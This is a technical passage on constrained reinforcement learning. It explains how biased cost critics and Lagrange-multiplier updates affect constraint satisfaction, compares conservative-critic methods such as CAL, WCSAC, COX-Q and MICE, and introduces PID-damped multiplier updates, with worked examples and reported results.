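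The problem is most severe in offline training, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot collect the data that would correct an underestimate. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, compared offline methods on four simulated robots with speed limits. BCQ-Lag, an offline method with a Lagrange multiplier, met the cost limit on one robot but ended with 8 to 64 times the permitted cost on the other three. Critic bias may not be the only cause, because a policy that only imitated the dataset also had 4 to 19 times the permitted cost, and Guo and colleagues did not measure the critics' errors.

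Sparse costs make it hard for a critic to learn the right cost level. At a cost of 25 per 1,000 steps, with one unit per costly step, only 2.5% of transitions carry any cost. Li and colleagues tested RAFALE against an implementation of Wu and colleagues' method that trains on batches of 12 transitions. At that rate, 74% of such batches would contain no costly step. Until the buffer holds a costly transition, the data support predicting zero cost everywhere. Wu and colleagues found that even a critic designed to overestimate costs did not do so early in training on PointButton2, a navigation task, and they attribute this to the task's sparse costs.

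A new critic can also underestimate cost simply because its predictions start near zero. This shortfall fades as slowly as a bootstrapped bias builds up. Suppose the true discounted cost is 6 and the limit in the same units is 2.5. With the 0.5% target copy, a critic that starts at zero needs about 11,000 updates to reach 2.5, and if it drives the dual update, λ stays at zero until then. This causes an early overshoot of the limit that does not persist.

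Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, describe a similar failure. λ usually starts small and can fluctuate or drift if the cost estimates are inaccurate. The penalty then stays too weak to move the policy out of regions with high reward and high cost. They use this failure to motivate their method but do not measure it separately.

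Underestimation can also make data collection more dangerous. Li, Kooij and Spaan let their agent explore beyond its current policy, but restrict each exploratory step so that the predicted cost stays within the limit d where possible. If d is 2.5, the true cost is 3 and the critic predicts 2, the rule allows a step towards higher cost when it should not. The researchers acknowledge that the rule relies on accurate cost estimates, which may not be available early in training. As a partial safeguard, the agent also adjusts its maximum step size using recently measured costs.

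### Episode endings

The critic's training target has to treat true terminations and time limits differently. If a robot falls over and this ends the episode, no further cost will occur, so the target should contain only the cost of the last step. If the episode stops at a time limit, the state is not final. Li and colleagues therefore keep bootstrapping through time limits in RAFALE and stop only at true terminations.

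Treating a time limit as a termination makes the critic underestimate future cost. Suppose costs average 0.025 per step, γ = 0.99 and episodes stop after 1,000 steps. A critic that bootstraps through the time limit predicts a discounted cost of 2.5. If the time limit is treated as a termination, the last transition of each episode has a target without future cost. A critic whose input does not show how much time is left then predicts 0.025/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 2.27. An episode cost limit of 25 converts to a discounted limit of 2.5, so a multiplier driven by this critic would allow an episode cost of about 27.5.

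The opposite mistake is to bootstrap through a fall as though the episode continued, which makes the critic's predictions too high. If a robot has a 1 in 200 chance of falling at each step, the correct prediction is about 1.67, but a critic that makes this mistake predicts up to 2.5, which is 50% too high. Because the episode ends at the fall, the critic has no data on what follows to correct its extrapolation.

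Published comparisons do not always handle episode endings consistently. When Li and colleagues ran Wu and colleagues' method as a baseline, they stopped bootstrapping at both terminations and time limits on five tasks, and at neither on the other two. On two of the five, which use the simulated robots Swimmer and HalfCheetah, the baseline's mean final costs were 16.6 and 15.5 against a limit of 10. If costs are spread evenly, stopping bootstrapping at time limits would explain an excess of about one unit, so most of the excess must have another source.

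### When the critic sets the multiplier

If the λ update uses the critic's average prediction, the summed-update bound constrains the predictions, not the true cost, so bias in the critic shifts the enforced limit. If the critic underestimates cost by a fixed fraction q, the true cost settles at d/(1 − q) instead of the intended limit d.

Selection bias grows with λ. Raising λ makes the policy safer, but it also steers the policy towards actions whose costs the critic underestimates more. Both changes lower the predicted cost, and λ stops rising when the prediction falls to the limit d. By then, the true cost has fallen by less than the predicted cost in the training log.

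### When the critic trains only the actor

If λ is updated from measured cost, critic bias no longer shifts the enforced limit directly, but it can still distort the policy. However, a constant error still has no effect on an ordinary Lagrangian actor, and a uniform scaling error is harmless in the long run because λ adjusts to offset it. If the critic predicts two thirds of every true cost, a λ 1.5 times as large produces exactly the same policy.

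λ needs time to reach this larger value. If it starts at zero and never returns to the floor, the summed-update bound holds with equality, so the average excess cost along the way is also 1.5 times as large. A cap on λ can turn this delay into persistent violation. Li and colleagues start λ at 0.4 on Swimmer and cap it at 0.5. In an ordinary Lagrangian with those settings, if 0.4 is correct for an accurate critic, a critic that underestimates all costs by more than 20% would need a λ above the cap.

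RAFALE's actor compares predicted cost with a threshold, so a constant error does affect it. The actor weights an action's cost gradient by max(0, λ + ρ(Q̂_c − h)), where h is the limit in the critic's units and ρ = 0.1. If every prediction is too low by b, raising λ by ρb restores the original weights. An error of 1.0 therefore requires raising λ by only 0.1, provided the cap allows it.

No value of λ can correct a wrong ranking. In the following example, an agent has a cost limit of 2 per decision, and its critic underestimates the cost of a shortcut:

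| Action | Reward | True cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 8 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Detour | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With correct costs, λ settles at 1.5, and the agent takes the shortcut and the detour equally often, for an average reward of 6.5 and an average cost of 2. With the critic's predictions, the shortcut scores 8 − 0.5λ and the detour 5 − λ, so raising λ makes the detour less attractive relative to the shortcut. The agent takes the shortcut every time, at a true cost of 3, and λ keeps rising.

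Once λ reaches 16, stopping scores as well as the shortcut. The agent can then meet the limit by stopping a third of the time, which reduces its average reward to 5.3. If λ is capped at 10, it never gets that high and the violation persists.

During online training, the agent produces data about the shortcut's true cost each time it takes it, so the critic should eventually correct this ranking. The failure is most likely to last where the critic cannot learn the difference, for example because the costly events are rare or the agent's sensors don't detect the hazard.

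Li and colleagues froze the critics from a RAFALE run on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and trained new actors against them at several fixed values of λ. Larger values shifted the actors towards actions with lower predicted cost, as intended. Whether this shift also lowers the true cost depends on the critic.

RAFALE's results suggest that this arrangement can tolerate ordinary critic errors. RAFALE uses a single cost critic with no correction for underestimation, and 34 of its 35 final policies had a mean cost within the limit. The exception, on HalfCheetah, had a mean cost of 10.9 against a limit of 10.

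### When the critic is too high

If λ is updated using the critic's cost estimates, overestimation makes the limit stricter than intended. λ is the reward gained per unit of additional cost allowed, so the lost reward is roughly λ times the bias. If λ is about 0.5 and the critic's estimate is 5 too high, the true cost settles at 20 instead of 25 and the policy loses about 2.5 units of reward.

If the bias is so large that no policy has a predicted cost below the limit, λ climbs to its cap. The actor then trains almost entirely to reduce cost and may learn to do very little. Without a cap, λ grows indefinitely, as it did when Roy and colleagues imposed an impossible constraint.

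Updating λ from measured cost limits this damage. If the critic overestimates every cost by half, λ ends up one third smaller, which offsets the error. If the critic wrongly labels one good action as dangerous, the agent may avoid it. But λ falls towards zero whenever measured cost stays below the limit, and at λ = 0 predicted cost no longer affects the actor, so the agent can try the action again. This correction fails when other actions keep the constraint active, because λ then stays positive.

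Guo and colleagues' comparison shows that pessimistic cost estimates can greatly reduce reward without guaranteeing safety. CPQ, an offline method without a multiplier, deliberately overestimates the cost of unfamiliar actions. It met the cost limit on three of the four robots, but its reward was −1.01 on the ant and 0.08 on the two-legged walker, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns in the dataset. Guo and colleagues' own method met the limit with rewards of 0.88 and 0.74. On the fourth robot, CPQ had 14.7 times the permitted cost.

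Gao and colleagues found that adding a larger constant to every cost estimate does not reliably reduce violations. In an ablation of their method, they replaced a learned addition to the cost with constants of 3, 5 and 15. The agent performed worse, and violated the constraint more often with 5 than with 3. A constant can tighten the enforced limit, but it gives the actor no information about which actions are dangerous.

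### What the bias measurements show about the cause

Two sets of measurements compare critics' predictions with the true discounted cost. Wu and colleagues trained SAC with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier on two tasks. During training, they periodically ran the current policy for 100 episodes and averaged the discounted costs to approximate the true value. The critic severely underestimated cost, and the agent satisfied its constraint poorly.

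Gao and colleagues tested two on-policy methods, the PID-controlled multiplier of Stooke and colleagues and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which solves a small constrained problem at each policy update instead of keeping a running multiplier. They compared each critic's cost predictions for various states with the average cost over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. Both critics consistently and significantly underestimated cost across several environments.

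Both papers plot the gap over training. Errors that keep the same sign are unlikely to come from sampling noise, especially with 1,000 episodes per estimate. But the predicted and measured costs must also be compared from the same starting states. Even a perfect critic's average prediction can be 10% lower over all visited states than over first states, so mixing the two would make an unbiased critic look biased.

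The measurements fit the selection argument well for SAC, whose actor follows the gradient of a critic that takes actions as input. That critic also learns from its own predictions for the actor's next actions. Wu and colleagues also tried 1, 10 and 20 updates per environment step on two tasks. More updates improved the reward of the existing off-policy methods but not their constraint satisfaction. If the critics had only been slow to learn, the extra training should have helped. However, the extra updates also gave the actor more chances to exploit the critic's errors, so the test does not fully separate the two explanations.

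The on-policy results are harder to explain. In these experiments, critics underestimate cost without replayed data, and they do so even in the PID method, which updates λ from measured cost rather than the critic's estimates. The selection argument also fits these methods less well. Gao and colleagues derive it for a critic that scores individual actions, but the critics in their algorithm predict the cost of a state under the current policy. Training such a critic involves no minimum over actions, and each new batch comes from the policy the critic evaluates.

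One possible cause of underestimation is the critic's starting value. Gao and colleagues estimate advantages by blending measured costs with critic predictions, using a blending parameter of 0.95. If the critic's training targets use the same blend with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, each complete refit removes 17% of a constant error, so about 16% of the initial shortfall remains after ten refits. This could explain underestimation early in training but not a bias that lasts for millions of steps. A lasting bias could come from penalties on large network weights, which pull predictions towards zero, or from mishandled time limits.

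Gao and colleagues argue that underestimation leads directly to constraint violations. The two do occur together, but this may be partly because violations increase the underestimation. A critic that is always 30% too low underestimates a true discounted cost of 2.5 by 0.75 and a cost of 6 by 1.8, so the error grows with the violation even if underestimation does not cause violations. If λ is set from measured cost, such a uniform error should delay the correction but not prevent it. Persistent violation would require wrong rankings, a capped λ or a fault in the multiplier's dynamics.

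Interventions provide stronger evidence. When Wu and colleagues removed the upward correction to cost estimates from their own method, it failed to reach a safe policy on two navigation tasks. Gao and colleagues raised cost estimates near previously visited unsafe states, which reduced both the measured bias and the violations. These results have a similar weakness, because raising cost estimates can make an agent more cautious even if the original critic was accurate. A more direct test would be to freeze the policy and keep training its critic on fresh episodes. If the gap between estimated and actual costs closed, selection or slow learning would be the likely cause. If it remained, the fault would lie in the training targets or the network's fit.

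## Conservative cost critics

A conservative cost critic counters underestimation by deliberately raising its cost estimates. Raising them all by the same amount would only tighten the cost limit, so it raises some more than others. Depending on the design, the increase is based on disagreement between several critics, the spread of possible outcomes, closeness to a known hazard, or a shortage of data.

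### Mean plus k standard deviations

Wu and colleagues use disagreement in Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), a version of SAC with an ensemble of E cost critics. The critics have the same architecture and learn from the same replayed data, but they start from different random weights. For each state and action, CAL combines their predictions into an upper confidence bound:

Q_UCB = mean of the E predictions + k · (their standard deviation)

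The standard deviation is a proxy for the uncertainty from limited data, and k sets its weight in Q_UCB. At each gradient step, CAL moves the actor against the gradient of Q_UCB, trains every critic, and then raises λ if the average Q_UCB over a replayed batch exceeds d.

Suppose the cost limit is d = 25 and four critics predict costs of 18, 22, 26 and 30 for the same policy. The predictions have a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 4.47.

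| Estimate | Value | Change in λ at α = 0.01 | True cost at which λ settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24.0 | −0.010 | 25.0 |
| Mean + 0.5 standard deviations | 26.2 | +0.012 | 22.8 |
| Highest prediction | 30.0 | +0.050 | 19.0 |
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 32.9 | +0.079 | 16.1 |

The last column assumes that the mean is right and the spread stays the same. The policy meets the cost limit on the mean estimate, but any k above 0.22 puts the estimate over the limit and raises λ. The divisor used in the standard deviation also matters at this scale. CAL's formula divides by E, whereas PyTorch divides by E − 1 by default, which gives a standard deviation of 5.16 here and a cost estimate of 26.6 at k = 0.5.

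In CAL, each critic's training target uses that critic's own prediction for the next state rather than Q_UCB. Bootstrapping therefore doesn't compound the added margin, though it still compounds underestimation by the individual critics.

CAL also computes the standard deviation separately for each state and action, then averages over the batch. The resulting margin can be large even when the critics' average estimates are the same. For example, if one critic predicts costs of 20 and 28 in two states and another predicts 28 and 20, both average 24, but the standard deviation is 4 in each state, so the signal for λ is 24 + 4k. The dual update requires only an estimate of the policy's overall cost, so the margin from differences that cancel across states is unnecessary there. It is more useful for the actor update, which compares actions within a state.

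### The augmented Lagrangian

The other half of CAL is a quadratic penalty in the actor's objective, known as an augmented Lagrangian. Wu and colleagues call its coefficient c. Since c already stands for the policy's cost sensitivity in the two-variable model, the coefficient is ρ here. With Q_UCB now standing for the batch average, the actor maximises

J_R − λ(Q_UCB − d) − (ρ/2)(Q_UCB − d)²

as long as λ + ρ(Q_UCB − d) is positive, and J_R alone otherwise. Differentiating this with respect to the estimated cost gives the weight that the actor actually puts on cost, an effective multiplier:

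λ_eff = max(0, λ − ρ(d − Q_UCB))

The dual update still changes λ at its usual pace, but λ_eff responds to the current estimate at once. With λ = 1 and ρ = 1 in the example above, estimates of 24, 26.2 and 32.9 give λ_eff values of 0, 2.2 and 8.9. The actor can therefore respond to excess cost before λ builds up, and it stops pushing cost down once cost has dropped below the limit, even if λ is still large.

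In the two-variable model, where x is the policy's deviation and m the multiplier's, the penalty changes only the policy update:

x ← x − η((a + ρc²)x + c·m)

The penalty raises the curvature from a to a + ρc², which adds damping that the problem may lack. With η = α = 0.1 and a = c = 1, the loop without a penalty took 52 updates to settle within 0.05 of the limit. With ρ = 1 and the same start, the excess cost shrinks by exactly 10% per update, so the cost never crosses the limit and is within 0.05 of it after 29 updates. The largest stable α doubles from 1 to 2. In the linear bandit, where a = 0 and no step size was stable, any α below ρ is now stable. But if ρ exceeds about 19 in the a = 1 example, a single policy step overshoots so far that the loop diverges.

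Wu and colleagues extend Platt and Barr's damped-spring argument to inequality constraints and show that a large enough ρ makes the updates shrink steadily near a local optimum. They also prove that the penalty does not move the local optima if standard curvature conditions hold and the optimal λ is positive whenever the constraint binds. The equilibrium is still the policy whose estimated cost equals d, so a biased estimate shifts the true cost exactly as much as it would without the penalty.

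The best test of the penalty on its own comes from RAFALE, which Li, Kim and Herbert trained with one ordinary cost critic and a λ driven by measured cost. RAFALE applies the penalty to each action's predicted cost instead of to the batch average. With a cost limit of 10, replacing the standard Lagrangian with the augmented one lowered the peak cost of evaluated policies from 444 to 126 on Walker2d and from 147 to 82 on Humanoid. On Hopper, it cut the excess cost accumulated over training by 62%. But with either objective, all ten final policies on Hopper and Walker2d met the limit, and on Humanoid the number that met it rose only from four of five to all five. The penalty mainly reduces overshoot, as the model predicts.

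### CAL's results

Wu and colleagues tested CAL on Safety Gym tasks and on simulated robots with speed limits, with six runs per task. They used four to six critics and set k to 0.5, except on one pushing task, where it was 0.8. The penalty coefficient was 10 on most tasks, 100 on the ant and 1,000 on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. On every task, CAL did better than three off-policy baselines given the same small amount of data, including SAC with a PID-controlled multiplier. It also reached rewards comparable to the best on-policy methods, which had 5 million samples. None of the five on-policy methods met the constraint on every task.

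In the ablations, raising k generally lowered cost during both training and testing, but too large a k held back reward. At k = 0, violations rose sharply, and the agent never settled on a safe policy on PointButton2 or CarButton1. Removing the penalty caused severe oscillations that hurt both reward and constraint satisfaction. Too large a penalty slowed reward improvement because the actor shifted back toward lower cost whenever Q_UCB exceeded the limit. Adding critics usually lowered cost, though the benefit was clear only on the harder CarButton2 task.

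CAL's conservative critic and its penalty also interact. On two tasks, Wu and colleagues compared full CAL at k = 0.5 with versions that had only the conservative critic, some with a much larger k. Full CAL had fewer violations and smaller cost swings. Some problems that seem to require a more pessimistic critic may therefore require more damping instead, so when training oscillates, it makes sense to try the penalty before raising k.

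#### The advertising trial

Wu and colleagues also ran CAL on a live advertising platform, where it set bids for 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. The policy scaled each bid by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Its reward was the advertisers' total payments, and its constraint was each advertiser's target return on investment. The platform collected 51.2 million bidding records a week under a fixed policy and allowed one policy update between weeks, so a bad estimate could harm bidding for seven days before anyone corrected it.

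| | CAL, payments | CAL, violation rate | Best baseline, payments | Lowest baseline violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 3 | 208.7 | 18.2% | 59.5 | 20.9% |
| Week 4 | 226.4 | 17.3% | 95.8 | 19.5% |

Payments are in thousands of normalised units. Among the baselines, the on-policy method CUP had the highest payments and the lowest violation rate in each week. CAL's payments were 2.4 to 3.5 times as high as CUP's, and its violation rate was two to three percentage points lower. CAL was still far from satisfying every constraint, and its payments had fallen from 656 in the first week.

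The trial provides little evidence about conservative critics in particular. It had no version with k = 0, and Wu and colleagues replaced the usual difference between cost and limit with an expression based on the ratio of the two critics, because the return target is a ratio. The result supports CAL as a whole in a setting where the policy can change only once a week.

### Tail averages and dropped quantiles

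Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), an earlier method, adds caution according to how variable the outcomes are. It replaces expected cost with the conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst fraction q of outcomes. For a normal distribution this is

tail average = mean + standard deviation · φ(z_q)/q

where φ is the standard normal density and z_q is the point with probability q below it. At q = 0.1, the setting that Wu and colleagues used when they ran WCSAC as a baseline, the multiple is 1.75. If episode costs have mean 24 and standard deviation 10, the tail average is 41.5, and a limit of 25 on it would rule the policy out.

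WCSAC's formula resembles CAL's, but its standard deviation measures the spread of a policy's costs, while CAL's measures disagreement within an ensemble of critics. Suppose a policy's episodes cost 0 nine times in ten and 100 otherwise, and the critics have learned this exactly. The ensemble then has no disagreement, so CAL's estimate is the true mean, 10. The average over the worst tenth is 100, and more data will not lower it, so constraining the tail average is permanently stricter than J_C ≤ d. This is the right choice for someone who cares about bad episodes, but it is stricter than necessary for correcting a critic's bias. Wu and colleagues also found WCSAC's learned variance less stable than the variance of an ensemble, and suggest this as one reason for its weaker results.

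COX-Q, published by Li, Kooij and Spaan in 2026, predicts a whole distribution of future cost. Each of its N cost critics outputs M quantiles. COX-Q pools and sorts all N·M values, drops the lowest k_c, and averages the rest:

Q̂ = (q_(k_c+1) + … + q_(NM)) / (NM − k_c)

If 18, 22, 26 and 30 are four pooled quantiles, dropping the lowest and averaging the rest gives 26, which also raises λ at d = 25. COX-Q takes this technique from truncated quantile critics, a method for ordinary reinforcement learning that drops the highest reward quantiles. The remaining quantiles form the critics' training targets, so a small upward shift compounds through bootstrapping, just as underestimation does. Changing k_c therefore affects the cost estimates more than this single calculation suggests.

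Li, Kooij and Spaan dropped cost quantiles only on the speed-limit tasks, where they used k_c = 5 with 5 critics of 25 quantiles each. Over ten runs per task, COX-Q reached high returns with test costs close to zero. On Humanoid, none of the baselines ran fast enough to break the limit, so the task doesn't test how they handle the constraint. The paper gives the episode cost limit on these tasks as 5 in the main text and 25 in the appendix. At either value, a final cost near zero leaves most of the allowed cost unused.

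Li, Kooij and Spaan kept all the quantiles on five navigation tasks with sparse costs, where dropping some can suppress learning. They updated both the actor and λ from a tail-based upper bound, as WCSAC does. Early in training, the critics still underestimated cost and the agent violated the limit of 10, but final costs were below it and the critics' measured bias shrank towards zero. COX-Q did about as well without its special exploration rule, and the researchers conclude that underestimation, rather than exploration, is the main obstacle when costs are sparse.

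In a driving simulator, a collision or driving off the road had a cost of 10, and the limit on average cost was 0.01. After one training run per method, COX-Q had 99 collisions in 2,000 overtaking episodes, compared with 186 for CAL. It had 12 at an intersection, compared with 23 for CAL, and 21 at a T-junction, compared with 36. COX-Q dropped no cost quantiles here, so these results don't test the effect of dropping them. The limit was also so strict that even at the intersection, COX-Q's 14 unsafe episodes, including two in which the car left the road, gave an average cost of 0.07, seven times the limit.

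### Extra cost near remembered hazards

Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), the method of Gao and colleagues, raises cost estimates only where the agent has already met danger. It works in four steps:

1. Store the states in which the previous policy incurred cost, compressed by a fixed random projection f.
2. For each new state s, find the ten nearest stored states s_i and compute an intrinsic cost c_I = √(Σ K(f(s), f(s_i))), where K = ξ/(distance² + ξ) and ξ = 0.001.
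3. Train the cost critic on the real cost plus β·c_I instead of the real cost alone.
4. Compare the critic's estimate with discounted costs from sampled episodes, and adjust β.

The kernel K makes the extra cost very local. If all ten neighbours coincide with the current state, c_I is 3.16 before normalisation. If they are all 0.1 away, it is 0.95, and if they are all 1 away, it is 0.10.

The adjustment in the last step is what separates MICE from a fixed safety margin. If ε is the critic's estimate minus the sampled cost, w the critic's step size and n the number of updates so far, then

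β ← max(0, γⁿ(β − wε/c_I))

An underestimate makes ε negative and raises β, while an overestimate lowers β. The factor γⁿ makes the extra cost shrink towards zero, and the proof that the critic converges to the right values depends on this. If the factor is applied as written, with γ = 0.99 and no bias to correct, β falls to 12% of its initial value after 20 updates and below 1% after 30. By update 500, γⁿ is 0.007 and a new underestimate hardly changes β. The proof also assumes a finite problem, a lookup table of values, and unlimited visits to every state and action, so it gives little assurance about a neural network whose bias lasts or returns.

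Gao and colleagues also bound the cost of each new policy by

J_C ≤ d − I + √(2φ)·γ·ε_max/(1 − γ)²

I is the total discounted intrinsic cost, φ limits how far the policy may move in one update, and ε_max is the largest average cost advantage in any state. With the paper's settings of φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 1,400·ε_max, so the bound is too loose to certify a limit of 25. The −I term is more informative because it shows that the intrinsic cost works partly by tightening the limit.

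Gao and colleagues added MICE to CPO and to the PID-controlled multiplier, then trained on four navigation and four speed-limit tasks with 10 million steps, six runs and a cost limit of 25. In their learning curves, the MICE versions had far fewer violations than the baselines at similar or better reward. On the speed-limit tasks, MICE stayed within the limit throughout training. It was as safe as Sauté and Simmer, two methods designed for zero violations, and earned more reward. On one navigation task, it also adapted to cost limits of 0 and 15. The critics' negative bias shrank towards zero.

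In the multiplier version, the intrinsic cost also enters the signal used to update λ. The lower violations therefore reflect both a better ranking of actions and a tighter limit, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Results were poor when Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant, which suggests that the ranking matters.

### Pessimism where data are thin

Some offline methods, such as CPQ, raise the estimated cost of actions that the dataset rarely contains. A loss of this kind is

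½ · average of (Q_c − target)² over the data − w · average of Q_c over unfamiliar actions

The second term rewards high cost estimates for unfamiliar actions, and the first pulls them back wherever there are data. If an action makes up a share p of the data in some state and a share u of the penalised sample, the loss is smallest at

Q_c = target + w·u/p

With w = 0.1 and u = 0.5, the cost estimate rises by 0.2 for an action that makes up a quarter of the data and by 5 for one that makes up 1%. The formula would give an action absent from the data an infinite estimate, and in practice only the network's smoothness and the limited length of training keep it finite. This helps to explain CPQ's very low reward on the ant and the walker.

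### When the critics are wrong together

Disagreement between critics reflects only the errors that differ between them, so it can miss the bias that threatens the constraint. Critics can share errors because they lack the same data, treat time limits in the same wrong way or start with predictions near zero. If a shared error lowers every prediction in the worked example by 11, the predictions are still 18, 22, 26 and 30, but the true cost is 35. The estimate at k = 0.5 is 26.2, which is 8.8 too low.

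When costs are sparse, critics that have seen no costly transition all predict zero cost. This probably explains why CAL's upper bound failed early in training on PointButton2, when caution would have been most useful. Gao and colleagues found that taking the higher of two cost critics' estimates reduced underestimation but did not remove it. They attribute the rest to the remaining correlation between the networks. In COX-Q, all critics learn from one pooled set of quantiles, and Li, Kooij and Spaan name the resulting loss of diversity as their method's main limitation.

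An ensemble of critics removes less of the bias when their errors are correlated. In the earlier example of ten equally costly actions, the lowest estimate from one critic whose errors have standard deviation σ was 1.54σ too low on average. Averaging four critics with independent errors halves this bias to 0.77σ. Adding half the critics' standard deviation (k = 0.5) reduces it to about 0.4σ, and removing it takes a k of about 1.2. If the critics' errors have a correlation of 0.75, averaging reduces the bias only to 1.39σ, k = 0.5 reduces it to 1.2σ, and removing it takes a k of about 4.4. The training data don't show how correlated the errors are, so the right k can't be determined from the ensemble.

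Much of the benefit in the independent case also comes from averaging rather than pessimism. Comparing an ensemble at k = 0 with one at k = 0.5 isolates the effect of pessimism, whereas comparing CAL with a single-critic method mixes the two effects.

### The price of caution

If the upper bound is above the true cost, every policy that satisfies the conservative constraint also satisfies the real one. However, the conservative constraint also excludes policies with true costs just below d, which are often the most rewarding. In the example with four critics, if the mean estimate is correct and the optimal λ is 0.5, the lost reward is about 1.1 units at k = 0.5 and 4.5 at k = 2. The loss is larger if λ rises as the limit tightens.

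The optimal λ usually rises when a conservative critic adds a margin to the cost estimate. If a policy can stay 10 units under the limit by giving up 100 units of reward, the optimal λ is at most 10. A margin of about 8.9, as at k = 2, leaves that policy about 1.1 units of room and raises the bound to about 95.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of pessimism on a trained policy. Their filter takes the highest cost prediction from an ensemble and makes an action less likely the more this prediction exceeds the cost allowance left in the episode. On HalfCheetah, the filter cut average cost by 81%, from 1.84 to 0.35, and return by 39%, although the unfiltered policy's average cost was already below the average allowance of 2.5. On the ant, it cut cost by 74% and raised return by 31%. A plausible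 reason for the difference is that, according to their diagnostics, the model's predictions were least accurate on HalfCheetah. The method doesn't use a λ at run time, but the lesson that pessimism reduces return most where the estimates are worst also applies to methods that use one.

#### How CAL fared in later papers

Li, Kim and Herbert provide the clearest evidence that k does not set a dependable margin. They ran CAL as a baseline for RAFALE, with five runs per task. They set k to 0.5 on every task except Humanoid, where they set it to 0 and instead used the highest prediction in the critics' training targets.

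| Task | Limit | CAL's mean final cost | CAL runs within the limit | CAL's reward as a share of RAFALE's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 10 | 16.6 | 1 | 44% |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 15.5 | 2 | 88% |
| Hopper | 10 | 12.2 | 1 | 101% |
| Walker2d | 10 | 6.3 | 4 | 91% |
| Ant | 10 | 11.1 | 4 | 82% |
| Humanoid | 10 | 0.1 | 5 | 81% |
| CarGoal | 25 | 12.3 | 5 | 66% |

With the same k, CAL was too lax on Swimmer and Hopper and too strict on CarGoal, where it incurred half the allowed cost and earned a third less reward than RAFALE. Across all seven tasks, 22 of CAL's 35 runs met the cost limit, compared with 34 for RAFALE.

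These runs differ from the original experiments. Wu and colleagues used the speed-limited robots' actual speed as the cost, which gives the critics a signal at every step, while the later tasks assign a cost of 1 to each step above a threshold. Li, Kim and Herbert also made 10 gradient updates per environment step instead of the usual 20. On five tasks, they did not bootstrap when an episode reached its time limit, which lowers the critics' estimates. Comparing the members of an ensemble doesn't reveal this error because it affects all of them.

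Li, Kooij and Spaan ran CAL with one update per step instead of the original 20. They report that 20 updates quickly make the policy too cautious when costs are sparse and binary, which suppresses reward. On the driving tasks, their version of CAL had 253 unsafe outcomes in 6,000 test episodes, compared with 330 for a SAC baseline with a Lagrange multiplier and 138 for COX-Q. These results again come from single training runs. Two groups thus found different faults in CAL on sparse costs, as one saw constraint violations and the other saw excess caution, and both changed settings that affect the critics. CAL's k, number of updates and penalty will probably need retuning for each kind of cost signal.

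### Limiting the price

Wu and colleagues argue that the method need not remain too cautious, because the margin should shrink by itself. The penalty keeps the policy near a local optimum, where the agent collects more data. The critics' estimates then move closer together, and the conservative limit moves towards the real one. On both tasks where they tracked this, the disagreement decayed towards zero and the upper bound approached the true cost. The second result matters more, because estimates can be close together and still be inaccurate. The argument applies only near the current policy. The agent may never try a better policy elsewhere because its estimated cost is uncertain, and without data from that policy the estimate stays uncertain.

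Correcting the bias directly, as MICE does, avoids having to guess k. But it requires sampled episodes to estimate the true cost, and those episodes already provide an unbiased signal for updating λ. When λ is updated from that signal, a pessimistic critic only has to rank actions correctly, even if its estimates of the cost level are wrong.

This suggests training the actor on Q_UCB and updating λ from measured cost. A margin that is the same for every action then has no effect on an ordinary Lagrangian actor, and λ enforces d itself instead of d minus the margin. The actor still favours actions whose cost the critics agree on. Suppose one action has reward 8 and a predicted cost of 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and another has reward 7 and a predicted cost of 3 with no disagreement. At k = 1 and λ = 1, the actor scores them 3 and 4 and takes the second. If this caution brings measured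 cost below the limit, λ falls. Once λ is below 0.5, the actor returns to the first action and collects the data that would resolve the critics' disagreement about its cost.

The same mechanism is a weakness when the uncertain action is dangerous. The actor multiplies the caution by λ, so the caution disappears when λ reaches zero, and a policy that has been safe for a long time may start trying risky actions again. λ then rises only after measured cost does. A small positive floor under λ would keep some of the caution, but it would also permanently penalise policies that already meet the limit.

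The evidence for this arrangement is indirect. CAL and the multiplier version of MICE update λ with their pessimistic cost estimates, as does COX-Q on the navigation tasks. RAFALE updates λ with measured cost but uses an ordinary critic. Its results suggest that measured cost accounts for most of the benefit, and that a conservative critic may add little where costs are frequent enough to learn. A direct test would run RAFALE or CAL on tasks with sparse costs, using each combination of critic (ordinary or conservative) and λ signal (measured cost or the critic's estimate).

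## Update rules that damp the multiplier

λ can overshoot even when the cost signal is accurate and current, because the ordinary dual update only sums past differences between cost and the limit d. Other update rules also respond to the latest difference or to its trend. These added terms use the same cost estimates, so each has its own sensitivity to noise, delay and bias.

### The PID rule

In control terms, the ordinary dual update is integral control. Stooke and colleagues add a proportional term and a derivative term, which makes it a PID controller. After each batch, the rule computes:

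1. Δ ← Ĵ_C − d, the current excess
2. ∂ ← max(0, Ĵ_C − Ĵ_prev), the rise since the previous estimate
3. I ← max(0, I + Δ), the running sum of excesses
4. λ ← max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)
5. Ĵ_prev ← Ĵ_C

The PID update is the ordinary dual update with step size α = K_I when K_P = K_D = 0. Suppose the cost limit d is 25, K_I = 0.01, K_P = K_D = 0.1 and the integral I is 100. If the cost estimate rises from 31 to 35, I becomes 110 and the proportional, integral and derivative terms give λ = 1.0 + 1.1 + 0.4 = 2.5, whereas the ordinary update would give 1.1. If the next estimate is 20, λ falls to 0.55, whereas the ordinary update would give 1.05.

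#### The proportional term

In the two-variable model of the loop, K_P has the same effect as the penalty coefficient ρ of an augmented Lagrangian. Setting K_P = 1 therefore damps the loop as much as ρ = 1 did, and cost never crosses the limit.

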